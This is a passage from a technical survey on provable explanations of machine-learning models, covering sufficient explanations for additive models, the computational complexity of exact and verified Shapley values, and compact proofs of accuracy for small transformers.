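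This is practical only if the groups are small, since a group of s features has 2ˢ possible sets of free features. A model with few interactions can still have a large group, because if feature 1 interacts with 2, 2 with 3, and so on, all of these features end up in one group.

### Nine benchmarks

Refaeli and colleagues trained two models on each of nine tabular datasets, one with all pairs of features and one with sparse pairs. The table compares their methods with the deletion algorithm at a radius of 0.1. Sizes are percentages of the features. The deletion algorithm was run with two orders, and the table shows the better result for size and for time separately.

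| Dataset | All pairs: size, new / deletion | All pairs: time, new / deletion | Sparse: size, new / deletion | Sparse: time, new / deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 25.7 / 45.2 | 63 / 2,200 s | 19.5 / 23.7 | 867 / 1,070 s |
| Bike Sharing | 33.5 / 36.3 | 61 / 1,137 s | 23.5 / 29.1 | 243 / 582 s |
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 / 2.7 | 127 / 3,082 s | 1.6 / 1.7 | 46 / 166 s |
| California Housing | 19.7 / 16.0 | 72 / 18 s | 15.7 / 15.8 | 50 / 10 s |
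| COMPAS | 50.6 / 39.9 | 26 / 1,806 s | 19.7 / 23.7 | 40 / 168 s |
| Diabetes | 10.2 / 9.8 | 38 / 142 s | 8.8 / 9.7 | 69 / 59 s |
| German Credit | 64.9 / 73.9 | 137 / 3,550 s | 31.3 / 54.8 | 216 / 1,620 s |
| Heart Disease | 29.1 / 27.1 | 131 / 2,766 s | 18.9 / 24.5 | 183 / 921 s |
| HELOC | 38.4 / 72.0 | 910 / 3,596 s | 21.1 / 55.2 | 710 / 2,991 s |

With sparse pairs, the new method gives smaller explanations than deletion on every dataset, though deletion is faster on California Housing and Diabetes. With all pairs, the new method is faster on eight datasets but gives smaller explanations on only four. Some of the biggest differences in size may be due to deletion runs that ran out of time. On German Credit with all pairs, for example, the fixed-order deletion run finished for only 4 of 200 inputs. VeriX+, which tests features in batches, is a stronger baseline. On Adult, its explanations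 were as small as the new method's (25.5% of the features), but its median time was 332 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for the new method.

Where the minimum length of an ordinary sufficient explanation is known, requiring strong sufficiency makes explanations only slightly longer. On California Housing, the method's strongly sufficient explanations averaged 1.57 features, while the shortest ordinary ones, found by exhaustive search, averaged 1.26. For one heart patient, the method returned five features, including chest-pain type and exercise-induced angina, while deletion returned eight. No strongly sufficient explanation for this patient has fewer than five features, but an ordinary sufficient explanation might.

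For Heart Disease, Refaeli and colleagues also let the continuous features vary over their whole range in the training data. This avoids the small radius that weakened the image explanations. The method still solved 60 of 61 cases, in about five minutes each, but the explanations grew from 29% to 61% of the 13 features.

### What additivity costs

Refaeli and colleagues compared the accuracy of models with pairs to that of plain additive models on four of the datasets. Adding pairs improved accuracy slightly on three of them. On California Housing, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 88.9% with all pairs and 87.8% with sparse pairs. On COMPAS, it rose from 66.5% to 67.4% with all pairs and 68.0% with sparse pairs. On Heart Disease, all three models classified 52 of the 61 test patients correctly. Explanations of the plain models took 1 to 6 seconds on average, compared with 40 to 243 seconds for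 the sparse models.

Larger components quickly make explanations too slow to compute. On Bike Sharing, going from order 2 to order 4 raised accuracy from 91.6% to just under 93%, but at order 4 the method produced an explanation within an hour for only 32% of the inputs.

Models without these restrictions are often more accurate. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares additive models with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on 24 datasets. It also introduces a model that lets a feature's curve depend on conditions on other features. This model closes a median of 37% of the accuracy gap between additive models and XGBoost in regression, and 31% in classification.

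Using neural networks for the curves may not help much either. In the experiments of *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), neural additive models were only marginally better than classical additive models, and worse on some datasets. Additive models built from boosted trees did well. These results weaken the case for the neural version. A classical model with spline curves could be about as accurate, and its smallest explanations take only polynomial time to find.

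Additive models suit tables in which each column means something by itself, such as income or blood pressure. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), they remain competitive with neural networks on such data, particularly when the dataset is small, but lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate. Images are an example, because the brightness of one pixel means little without its neighbours.

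The number of features matters too. The proofs in this section cover models with at most 30 features. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) trains additive models on data with up to 5,000 features, which form about 12.5 million pairs, so training has to select a few hundred features and pairs.

Someone who has an ordinary network can try to convert it into an additive model. Refaeli and colleagues trained networks on two datasets, detected their most important interactions and fitted sparse additive models with just those interactions. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on Diabetes and from 86.9% to 83.6% on Heart Disease, but the method could explain every test input. The guarantee covers only the additive model, and the original network may classify the same patient differently.

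## Shapley values, exact and bounded

When features interact, a feature no longer adds one fixed amount to the score, and the Shapley value averages the different amounts it adds. Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way for cooperating players to divide a profit, and in SHAP the features are the players.

Let v(S) be the output we expect from the model when we know only the features in S. The Shapley value of feature i, out of n features, is

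φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

We return to the rule "x2 or (x1 and x3)" and the boiler (1,1,0), which is old, has a tripped alarm and was recently serviced. If all eight boilers are equally likely, v is 5/8 when we know nothing and 3/4 when we know only the age. It is 1 whenever we know about the alarm, and 1/2 when we know about the service but not the alarm. The table shows how much v changes as we learn each feature.

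| Order | x1 (old) | x2 (alarm) | x3 (service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 3/8 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 3/8 | 0 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/8 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/8 |
| Average | 1/24 | 5/12 | −1/12 |

Every row adds up to 1 − 5/8 = 3/8, because v always starts at 5/8 and ends at 1. The three Shapley values therefore also add up to 3/8.

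### Choosing the value function

The model needs a value for every feature, so v(S) depends on what values we give the features outside S. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three choices. *Conditional* SHAP averages the output over inputs that agree with x on S. *Interventional* SHAP keeps x's values for the features in S and draws the others from their overall distribution, ignoring any correlation with S. *Baseline* SHAP takes the others from a single reference input. The popular programs KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute interventional values.

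The first two choices agree if the features are independent, as they are for the eight boilers. Suppose instead that half of a fleet is both old and overdue for service, and the other half is neither. A model recommends inspection exactly when a boiler is old. For an old boiler, interventional SHAP gives 1/2 to age and 0 to service. Conditional SHAP gives 1/4 to each, because knowing that a boiler is overdue reveals that it is old. Interventional values reflect what the model computes, but they average over boilers that aren't in the fleet, such as old ones with a recent service.

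Baseline values can change a lot with the reference. For the boiler (1,1,0) and the original rule, the reference (0,0,0) gives the alarm a score of 1 and every other feature a score of 0. With the reference (0,0,1), the scores are 1/3, 5/6 and −1/6. A claim that a Shapley value is exact therefore has to specify v, much as a claim about a circuit has to specify the patching rule.

### Where exact values are easy to compute

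The formula sums over exponentially many sets of features, but for some models the values can be computed faster. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for independent features, Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time exactly when the model's average output can. One direction is simple, since the average is the model's output minus the sum of the Shapley values.

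For the other direction, suppose we toss a coin for each feature of the boiler (1,1,0). On heads we keep the feature's value, and on tails we draw a new one at random. Each feature then keeps its original value with probability 3/4, independently of the others. The average output under these probabilities is 51/64, which is also the average of v(S) over all eight sets S. A biased coin gives more weight to small or large sets, and with enough different coins we can solve for the total of v(S) over the sets of each size. The Shapley formula weights sets only by their size, so these totals are enough to compute Shapley values. The program computes the totals once with feature i at its actual value and once with it at the other value.

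A program can compute Shapley values in polynomial time for linear regression models, decision trees and ensembles that add up the outputs of trees. For classifiers that output 0 or 1, the average output depends on how many inputs get output 1, so computing Shapley values takes polynomial time for decision diagrams but is #P-hard for perceptrons and ReLU networks. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that it is #P-hard even for logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability.

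*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a direct algorithm for computing Shapley values on a class of logical circuits that includes decision trees and diagrams. These circuits are *deterministic*, meaning that no two inputs of an OR gate can be true together, and *decomposable*, meaning that the inputs of an AND gate share no features. Probabilities then add at OR gates and multiply at AND gates. The formula "x2 or (x1 and x3)" isn't deterministic, because both parts can be true together. "x2 or (not x2 and x1 and x3)" computes the same function and is deterministic, so its average is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. Dropping either condition makes Shapley values #P-hard to compute.

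Shapley values are sometimes hard even to approximate. Some classifiers are lists of rules, any one of which is enough for "inspect". A program can efficiently approximate how many inputs such a list accepts. But Arenas and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient program can approximate Shapley values for these lists to a chosen relative accuracy, or even reliably tell which of two features has the higher value. This is true even if the rules are monotone, although sufficient explanations of monotone classifiers are easy to find.

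### How the distribution changes the problem

Real features are rarely independent, and correlation makes conditional SHAP much harder. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that outputs one of its features. Its conditional SHAP values are NP-hard to compute if the inputs follow a naive Bayes distribution, and #P-hard if the distribution is given by a dataset. The second result is surprising because averaging a model over a dataset takes one pass, but each set S selects its own rows to average over. Under standard assumptions, therefore, no repair to the original TreeSHAP algorithm can make it compute exact conditional values in polynomial time.

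Using a dataset allowed Bassan and colleagues to find global probabilistic explanations efficiently, even for neural networks, so a dataset doesn't make every kind of explanation harder to find.

Changing the value function can make Shapley values tractable again. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* proves that interventional and baseline Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and sums of decision trees, even if a hidden Markov model generates the inputs. Such a model generates features in sequence from an unobserved state, and it can represent any dataset as a special case.

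For neural networks and forests that vote, even baseline values are hard to compute. The proof for forests starts from a 3-SAT problem with m conditions. For each condition, Marzouk and colleagues build a tree that votes "yes" if the condition holds and an extra feature equals 1. They then add m − 1 trees that always vote "no", so a majority votes "yes" only if all m conditions hold and the extra feature is 1. If the input is all ones and the reference all zeros, each set S corresponds to one way of assigning values to the variables. The extra feature's Shapley value is therefore positive exactly when some assignment meets all the conditions. Summed trees avoid this problem because the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so each tree can be handled separately.

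*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extends the tractable cases to tensor trains. A tensor train has a set of matrices for each feature. The feature's value selects one of them, and multiplying the selected matrices gives the output. Averaging over an independent feature only requires averaging its matrices, not trying every combination of values. With enough processors working in parallel, the computation time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the model's size. Tensor networks with arbitrary connections have no such guarantee.

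The result also covers some neural networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing their Shapley values takes polynomial time if the number of units per layer is bounded, even if the number of layers is not. The problem remains hard if only the number of layers is bounded.

### Bounding the values of an ordinary network

*Verified SHAP* works with ordinary neural networks. Boetius and colleagues mostly use interventional values, with 100 background examples as the distribution. Instead of computing v(S) for one set at a time, their program bounds it for a whole group of sets:

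1. Give each feature a switch that is 1 if the feature is known and 0 if it isn't. The switches mix the input x with a background example z, so that feature j gets the value mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)zⱼ. Averaging the network's output over the background examples gives v.
2. Start with one group that contains every set. Let its switches take any value from 0 to 1, and use linear bounds to enclose v for the whole group.
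3. Multiply each group's bounds by its total weight in the Shapley formula, and add up the results to get bounds on the Shapley values.
4. Choose the groups that contribute most to the gap between the bounds. Split each of them in two by setting one switch to 1 in one half and 0 in the other. The program picks the switch to which the output might be most sensitive, according to bounds on the gradient.
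5. Stop splitting a group once its lower and upper bounds are equal. Repeat until the bounds on the Shapley values are tight enough, or until they meet.

The program can find the total weight of the sets in a group without listing them. If s switches are set and r of them are 1, the total weight is 1 / [(s + 1) × C(s, r)], where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from s.

We can illustrate this with x3, the recent service, for the boiler (1,1,0). To keep the example short, we bound the change v(S ∪ {x3}) − v(S) directly and assume that the bounds on each group are perfect. The change lies between −1/4 and 0, which gives the first bounds on the Shapley value. Splitting on the alarm gives two groups of sets, each with weight 1/2. If S includes the alarm, the change is exactly 0, so that group doesn't need to be split further. If it doesn't, the change lies between −1/4 and −1/8.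 The Shapley value therefore lies between −1/8 and −1/16. Splitting the second group on age gives a change of −1/4 with weight 1/6 and a change of −1/8 with weight 1/3. The weighted changes add up to −1/12, the exact Shapley value.

The real program bounds v itself, so one run covers all the features. For a linear model, the method can give exact values without splitting, because a feature's effect is the same for every set. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so a group needs no further splitting once it lies within one piece. In the worst case, the program still has to separate all 2ⁿ sets.

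### How far the bounds reach

Boetius and colleagues compared their program with ExactSHAP, which goes through every set. The table gives median times over ten inputs per dataset. "Within 10%" means that, for every feature, the midpoint of the bounds is off by at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the program ran out of memory or exceeded the 600-second limit.

| Dataset | Features | Hidden layers | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact | ExactSHAP |
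|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 2 of 32 units | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s | 4 s |
| German | 20 | 1 of 8 | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s | 9 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 1 of 8 | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s | – |
| Default | 23 | 3 of 64 | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s | – |
| Auto | 25 | 2 of 32 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s | – |
| Steel | 27 | 2 of 8 | 37 s | 322 s | – | – |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 2 of 32 | 49 s | 322 s | – | – |
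| Annealing | 38 | 2 of 32 | 269 s | – | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 2 of 32 | 13 s | – | – | – |

The bounds for Sonar may be too wide to show whether a feature's score is positive or negative. The 60 scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so many of them are probably smaller than the margin, which is 10% of the output. In a separate test on one Sonar input, the margin fell to 1.13% after 400 seconds.

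The size of the network seems to matter less than how many groups the program has to separate before the network behaves almost linearly in each. On Mushroom, Boetius and colleagues increased the hidden layer to 32,768 units, and the time grew only in proportion to the number of weights. But the program found no tight bounds for a lung cancer network with 56 features and just two hidden layers of four units. It also failed on two other datasets, with 28 and 58 features. Wide initial bounds strongly predict a long run. The type of unit also matters. Replacing the ReLUs in the Mushroom network with tanh units, which follow a smooth curve, raised the time for exact values from 25 to 670 seconds.

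The program divided an MNIST image of a 2 into an 8-by-8 grid of patches and used an all-zero image as the reference. It found each patch's exact contribution to the network's score for "4" in 34 seconds, although there are 2⁶⁴ sets of patches. This was possible because v was constant over many of the sets, presumably since much of a digit image is already black. The values are for patches rather than pixels, and they hold only for that reference.

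Statistical estimates are much faster, but a single run doesn't show how large its error is. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times on Mushroom, with as many samples as fitted in memory, took 346 seconds, and the largest errors were still greater than those of *Verified SHAP*. For most users an estimate is probably good enough. Exact values are more useful for testing the estimators, which researchers could previously do only on networks with fewer features or on simpler models.

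### Exact values that mislead

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) and later papers, Huang and Marques-Silva argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. For the boiler (1,1,0), the alarm alone is the only subset-minimal sufficient explanation and the only subset-minimal contrastive one. Age and service appear in neither, yet their Shapley values are 1/24 and −1/12.

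Marques-Silva gives a worse case in *Logic-Based Explainability*. A regression tree outputs 1/2 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it outputs 0 unless x3 = 1, in which case it outputs 9/2 or 9/4 depending on x2. x3 can be 0, 1 or 2, and all inputs are equally likely. For the input (1,1,2), fixing x1 guarantees the output whatever x2 and x3 are, but the Shapley values are 0 for x1, −1/16 for x2 and −1/4 for x3. The score for x1 is 0 because positive and negative effects cancel. When we know nothing else, learning that x1 = 1 lowers the expected output from 13/16 to 1/2. When we already know that x3 = 2, it raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2.

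The exact zero depends on carefully chosen outputs, but the cancellation can happen in any model where a feature sometimes raises and sometimes lowers the output. (Marques-Silva counts outputs within 1/2 of each other as the same, which would make x3 sufficient too. The example works if any change counts.)

One reply is that these scores correctly answer a different question, which is how this boiler differs from the average one. Age deserves some credit on that question, because learning that a boiler is old raises the chance of an inspection from 5/8 to 3/4. Age is irrelevant only once we know about the alarm. This reply seems right, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to know what triggered the inspection. The owner might take a score of −1/12 for the recent service to mean that the service made an inspection less likely for this boiler, when it made no difference. *Verified SHAP* could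 prove that the score is exact, but the owner would still have the wrong explanation. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and say that they aim to compute a widely used quantity, not to defend it.

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy certain reasonable conditions, such as giving 0 to a feature that never changes v. Defenders of SHAP can also cite this result, but the conditions apply once v has been chosen, so they can't show that v is a good choice.

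Several researchers have therefore proposed changing v. One proposal replaces the model's output with 1 if that output counts as the same as the one being explained, and with 0 otherwise. For the regression tree, this gives x1 a score of 1/2 and the other features 0. It doesn't help with the boiler, whose output is already 1 or 0.

A stricter option sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and to 0 if it isn't. For the boiler (1,1,0), the alarm then scores 1 and the other features score 0. For the boiler (1,1,1), which has two minimal sufficient explanations, the alarm scores 2/3 and the other two features score 1/6 each. These scores summarise all the sufficient explanations, and a feature that occurs in no minimal one always gets 0. But they take a lot of computation for neural networks, because finding v for even a single set now means checking whether that set is sufficient. Boetius and colleagues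 leave other value functions to future work.

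## A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Mechanistic interpretations describe how a model uses its input features, while sufficient explanations and Shapley values describe only which features matter. Gross and colleagues were the first to use a mechanistic interpretation to shorten a proof about a transformer. Their model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. They chose a simple task to find out whether a compact proof about a transformer was possible.

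### The model and its algorithm

The transformer has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP (the small ReLU network that usually follows attention). It represents each number as a vector of 32 values, scores each of the 64 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and these got 99.92% of all possible sequences right on average.

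The scores come from the attention head and a direct path that bypasses it. The head takes a weighted average over the four numbers. Its QK circuit sets the weights, and its OV circuit determines what each number adds to the scores. The direct path depends only on the last number in the sequence.

Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. In the sequence (50, 12, 30, 7), 50 therefore gets practically all the attention. In (50, 49, 49, 49), it gets only about 53%, so small errors matter more. The head copies a number by raising that number's score more than any other score. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. The direct path and the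 order of the numbers have little effect.

The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. A table has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row. Singular value decomposition splits any table into a sum of rank-one parts, ordered from largest to smallest. Here the first part is about 620 times as large as the second, so the table is nearly rank one. Its rows are roughly multiples of one list of 64 values, which rise with the number attended to.

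### What the theorem says

The theorem covers all 64⁴ sequences and counts them equally:

the share of sequences t for which M(t) = max(t) is at least b.

Running a program C on the weights of M gives the bound b. A general argument, written by hand, shows that C's result is never higher than the true accuracy of any model of this design. The computation needed to run C counts as the length of the proof, because the general argument is short by comparison and the same for every model. The time spent finding the interpretation doesn't count. The argument assumes exact numbers, but the program uses rounded ones, and Gross and colleagues leave accounting for the rounding to future work.

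Someone who knows nothing about the model's algorithm can still use less computation by proving a lower accuracy. Running the model on half the inputs takes half the computation and proves an accuracy of up to 50%. An interpretation is useful for the proof only if it gives a better tradeoff than this.

### Three proofs

| Proof | Operations | Average bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
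| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence, so its bound is the exact accuracy.

The cubic proof is named for the computation it needs, which grows with the cube of the number of possible values (here 64). It checks only "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). To see why this is enough, take the sequence (50, 12, 30, 7) and some wrong answer. The head's contribution to the wrong answer's lead over 50 is a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute. Suppose that the four numbers, in order, have weights 6, 1, 2 and 1 and contribute −10, 5, 4 and 3.

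| Sequence | Weighted sum | Total weight | Lead of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 12, 12, 7) | −47 | 9 | −5.2 |
| (50, 30, 30, 7) | −41 | 11 | −3.7 |
| (50, 12, 30, 7) | −44 | 10 | −4.4 |

The mixed sequence's sum and total weight are each halfway between those of the two pure sequences, so its lead lies between theirs. The direct path adds the same amount in all three cases, because the last number is the same. So if 50 wins in both pure sequences, it also wins in the mixed one. The order of the numbers complicates this slightly, so the program assumes the order that helps the wrong answer most. It then checks at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations and adds up the sequences they cover.

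The cubic proof reduces computation more for longer sequences, because it still involves only three numbers at a time. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far too many for any computer. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and gives an average bound of 88.4%. For five and ten numbers, the bounds are 94.1% and 91.4%.

The sub-cubic proof avoids going through combinations of three numbers:

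1. For each pair of a largest and a last number, the program chooses a gap. It treats all numbers at least that far below the largest as one group and assumes the most harmful member of the group.
2. If a sequence contains a smaller number within the gap, the program counts the sequence as an error.
3. The program bounds the attention, the copying and the direct path separately, looking at no more than two numbers at a time, and adds up the worst results.

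The first step relies on the interpretation. Because small numbers draw little attention, even the most harmful one usually can't change the answer.

### Pessimal ablation and the mean+diff trick

Researchers often test an interpretation by patching the parts of the model that it leaves out. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. By the usual standards, position is therefore irrelevant. A proof needs more, because the effect of position could still change the answer on some sequences. Gross and colleagues use *pessimal ablation*, which gives the unexplained parts whatever values would hurt the model's performance most. If the model still answers correctly, it would do so for any values those parts could take.

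Pessimal ablation gives a useless bound if it replaces too much of the model with worst-case values. If the attention weights could take any values, the worst case would put no weight on the largest number, and the lower bound on accuracy would be 0%. The interpretation therefore has to limit how bad the worst case can be.

Bounding two parts separately can also combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose the model's margin of safety is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and we want its lowest value without trying every combination of x, y and z.

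| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f, x = 1 | 10 | 0 |
| f, x = 2 | 12 | 0 |
| g, z = 1 | −10 | 0 |
| g, z = 2 | −9 | 1 |

The lowest possible total is 0. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 + (−10) = −10, which is far too low because it uses y = 2 in f and y = 1 in g.

The mean+diff trick replaces f by its average over x, which is 11 for y = 1 and 0 for y = 2. The lowest sum of this average and g is 0, at y = 2 and z = 1. We then add the most negative difference between f and its average, which is 10 − 11 = −1. This gives a bound of −1, close to the true value. With 64 values for each variable, the trick takes a few thousand steps instead of 262,144.

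The trick works when f depends mostly on y and only slightly on x. We know from the interpretation which parts of the model behave like this. For example, the direct path hardly changes with the last number, so its average is a good substitute. Without the trick, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

### Does understanding shorten proofs?

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of writing the program and measured how much of the model each one left unexplained. Their measure, *unexplained dimensionality*, counts the numbers needed to describe the parts that the program treats as black boxes. Brute force treats the whole model as a table with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof uses five smaller tables with about 2¹⁴ entries in total, and the sub-cubic proofs leave about 2¹² to 2¹³ numbers unexplained.

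Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which Gross and colleagues take as a sign that compact proofs require understanding. But the link is partly true by construction, because a program with more black-box entries to go through generally takes longer to run.

A better test keeps the program the same and compares models. The closer a model's attention table is to rank one, the better the interpretation fits that model. For programs that use a rank-one approximation, models with a better fit tended to have tighter bounds. The trend was clearest for the simplest of these programs, where the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. For models that take five to twenty numbers as input, it accounted for between 22% and 42%.

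Across different programs, however, those that use more of the interpretation have *worse* bounds. Gross and colleagues explain this as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. These programs replace more of the model with a simplified version, which loses information.

The cubic proof needs very little explanation of the mechanism, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that non-vacuous bounds generally require such an explanation. In *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), an interview for the podcast AXRP, Gross told Daniel Filan that the proof uses only one insight, that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single number. This reduces the computation the proof needs by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than 5 percentage points. Using the rest of the interpretation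 reduces the computation by another factor of 16 and lowers the bound by 25 points.

The extra saving would matter more for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion combinations of three tokens but only 2.5 billion pairs.

Trying to shorten a proof can also reveal gaps in the interpretation. Gross and colleagues could not find an efficient bound for the OV circuit without multiplying out its matrices, apparently because they don't know how the circuit copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. But they acknowledge that the proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insights about the model.

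### How small errors add up

The attention table is the product of four matrices. To save more computation, a program can combine the largest rank-one parts of each matrix exactly and bound the remainder, instead of multiplying the matrices in full. The remainder looks like random noise and hardly affects the model, but this is difficult to prove with little computation.

The program needs a bound on how far the noise could raise one number's attention score relative to another's. Before the model rescales these scores, raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score. The table shows bounds for the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely. The last column divides each bound by 7, which gives the gap between two numbers that noise of that size could cancel.

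| Method | Bound on the noise | Gap it could cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Add up row differences, after multiplying some of the matrices | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Add up row differences, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

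The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The row-difference method multiplies the absolute value of each entry in one matrix by the largest difference that entry could cause through the next matrix, then adds the results. It ignores signs, so positive and negative contributions never cancel.

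With the bound of 5.7, the noise can't cancel a difference of even 1 between two numbers, but with the bound of 97, the program has to allow for noise that cancels a difference of nearly 14. A bound of 2,732 is useless because the numbers differ by at most 63. Across all the models, the average accuracy bound is 67.5% with the row-difference method and 31.6% with the other method, which takes less computation.

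A simplified calculation shows why the worst case grows so fast. Each entry in a product of these four matrices is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If every term is 1 or −1 with random signs, the sum is typically around 181, because most of the terms cancel. If we know only the sizes of the terms and not their signs, we have to allow for a sum as large as 32,768. Adding another 32-by-32 matrix to the product would multiply the typical sum by less than 6 and the worst case by 32.

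Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise and see it as the main obstacle to compact proofs. An interpretation is a short description of a pattern, and noise has no pattern to describe. They suspect that even when running a network shows that errors don't build up across its layers, there is often no short explanation of why.

Gross mentioned several possible remedies. Developers could train the network further to remove the noise, though some of it comes from parts that are useful on other inputs. Filan suggested calculating a random sample of the entries, which would give a guarantee that holds with high probability, and Gross said he was looking for someone to work on this. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, has proposed replacing the proof with an estimate.

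### MLP layers and more depth

Multiplying out four matrices takes a manageable amount of computation, even for a fairly large model. Gross told Filan that the main difficulty comes from nonlinear functions between the matrices, because the program then has to consider all the ways they might interact. This can take as much computation as running the model on every input.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a single MLP layer with 512 ReLU units in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Their transformer adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after division by 59, so the answer for 40 and 30 is 11. Its attention is constant, so the MLP layer is the hard part. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into this layer and what comes out, but they had to run the layer on every input to confirm it.

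Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Each unit responds to the inputs a and b as a wave with its own phase φ, meaning that the wave is shifted by φ. The unit's effect on the score for an answer c is also a wave, with almost exactly twice that phase. With infinitely many units, the sum of these effects would be

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

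where φ runs from −π to π and k is one of a handful of frequencies that the model uses. The right-hand side is highest when c is the correct answer.

The real layer has finitely many units, so it works like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, one per unit. To bound the error, a program needs only the positions and widths of the rectangles and a limit on how steep the curve can be. The amount of computation grows with the number of units plus the number of possible answers, so the program doesn't have to run the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

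The bound is non-vacuous because the proved error is smaller than the integral. But it applies to the layer's output, not to the model's accuracy. Gross described such bounds to Filan as "kind of bad". Some rectangles overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and nobody knows why these errors cancel as well as they do. The noise in the attention table caused the same kind of difficulty.

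*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model with several layers that writes simple stories. It uses a crosscoder, a separately trained network that describes the activations in all layers with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Gross and colleagues had to write a new proof by hand for each task, whereas a crosscoder could in principle supply the interpretation for any model. The proof would bound the model's average error on a dataset rather than on all possible inputs.

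The proof goes through the model layer by layer and tracks how far the crosscoder's description could be from the real activations:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from this layer,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. This formula shows why depth makes the problem worse. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10. In a talk in 2024, Gross and colleagues had already listed this exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem.

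The new error comes largely from interactions between features. To avoid checking every combination, the proof assumes that a single feature dominates at each MLP unit and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for 30% of the total on average. A penalty during training raised this to 80%, but the crosscoder's description of the activations became about 20% less accurate.

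According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the bounds are non-vacuous within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the full model. Gross also told Filan that the method might take at least as much compute as brute force. Before the study was finished, Gross estimated that checking interactions would take as much compute as running the model n² times, where n is the number of features. The crosscoder in the main experiments has 1,536 features, so this would equal about 2.4 million runs.

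### Proof length as a grade

Gross began this work because he wanted proofs about neural networks, but he now mainly uses a proof's length and the tightness of its bound to judge interpretations.

Filan asked why researchers shouldn't instead use causal scrubbing, a test that randomises whatever an explanation treats as unimportant and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. Gross replied that an explanation consisting of the whole network would pass perfectly. Rewarding short explanations doesn't fix this, because "it outputs the largest number" is short and, for a perfect model, true, but doesn't explain how the model does it. Neither explanation helps with a compact proof, because the first leads to brute force and the second leaves the program to check everything. Gross therefore thinks that proof length would be a good target for AI systems that search for interpretations,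 because they couldn't score well with an explanation that merely sounds right.

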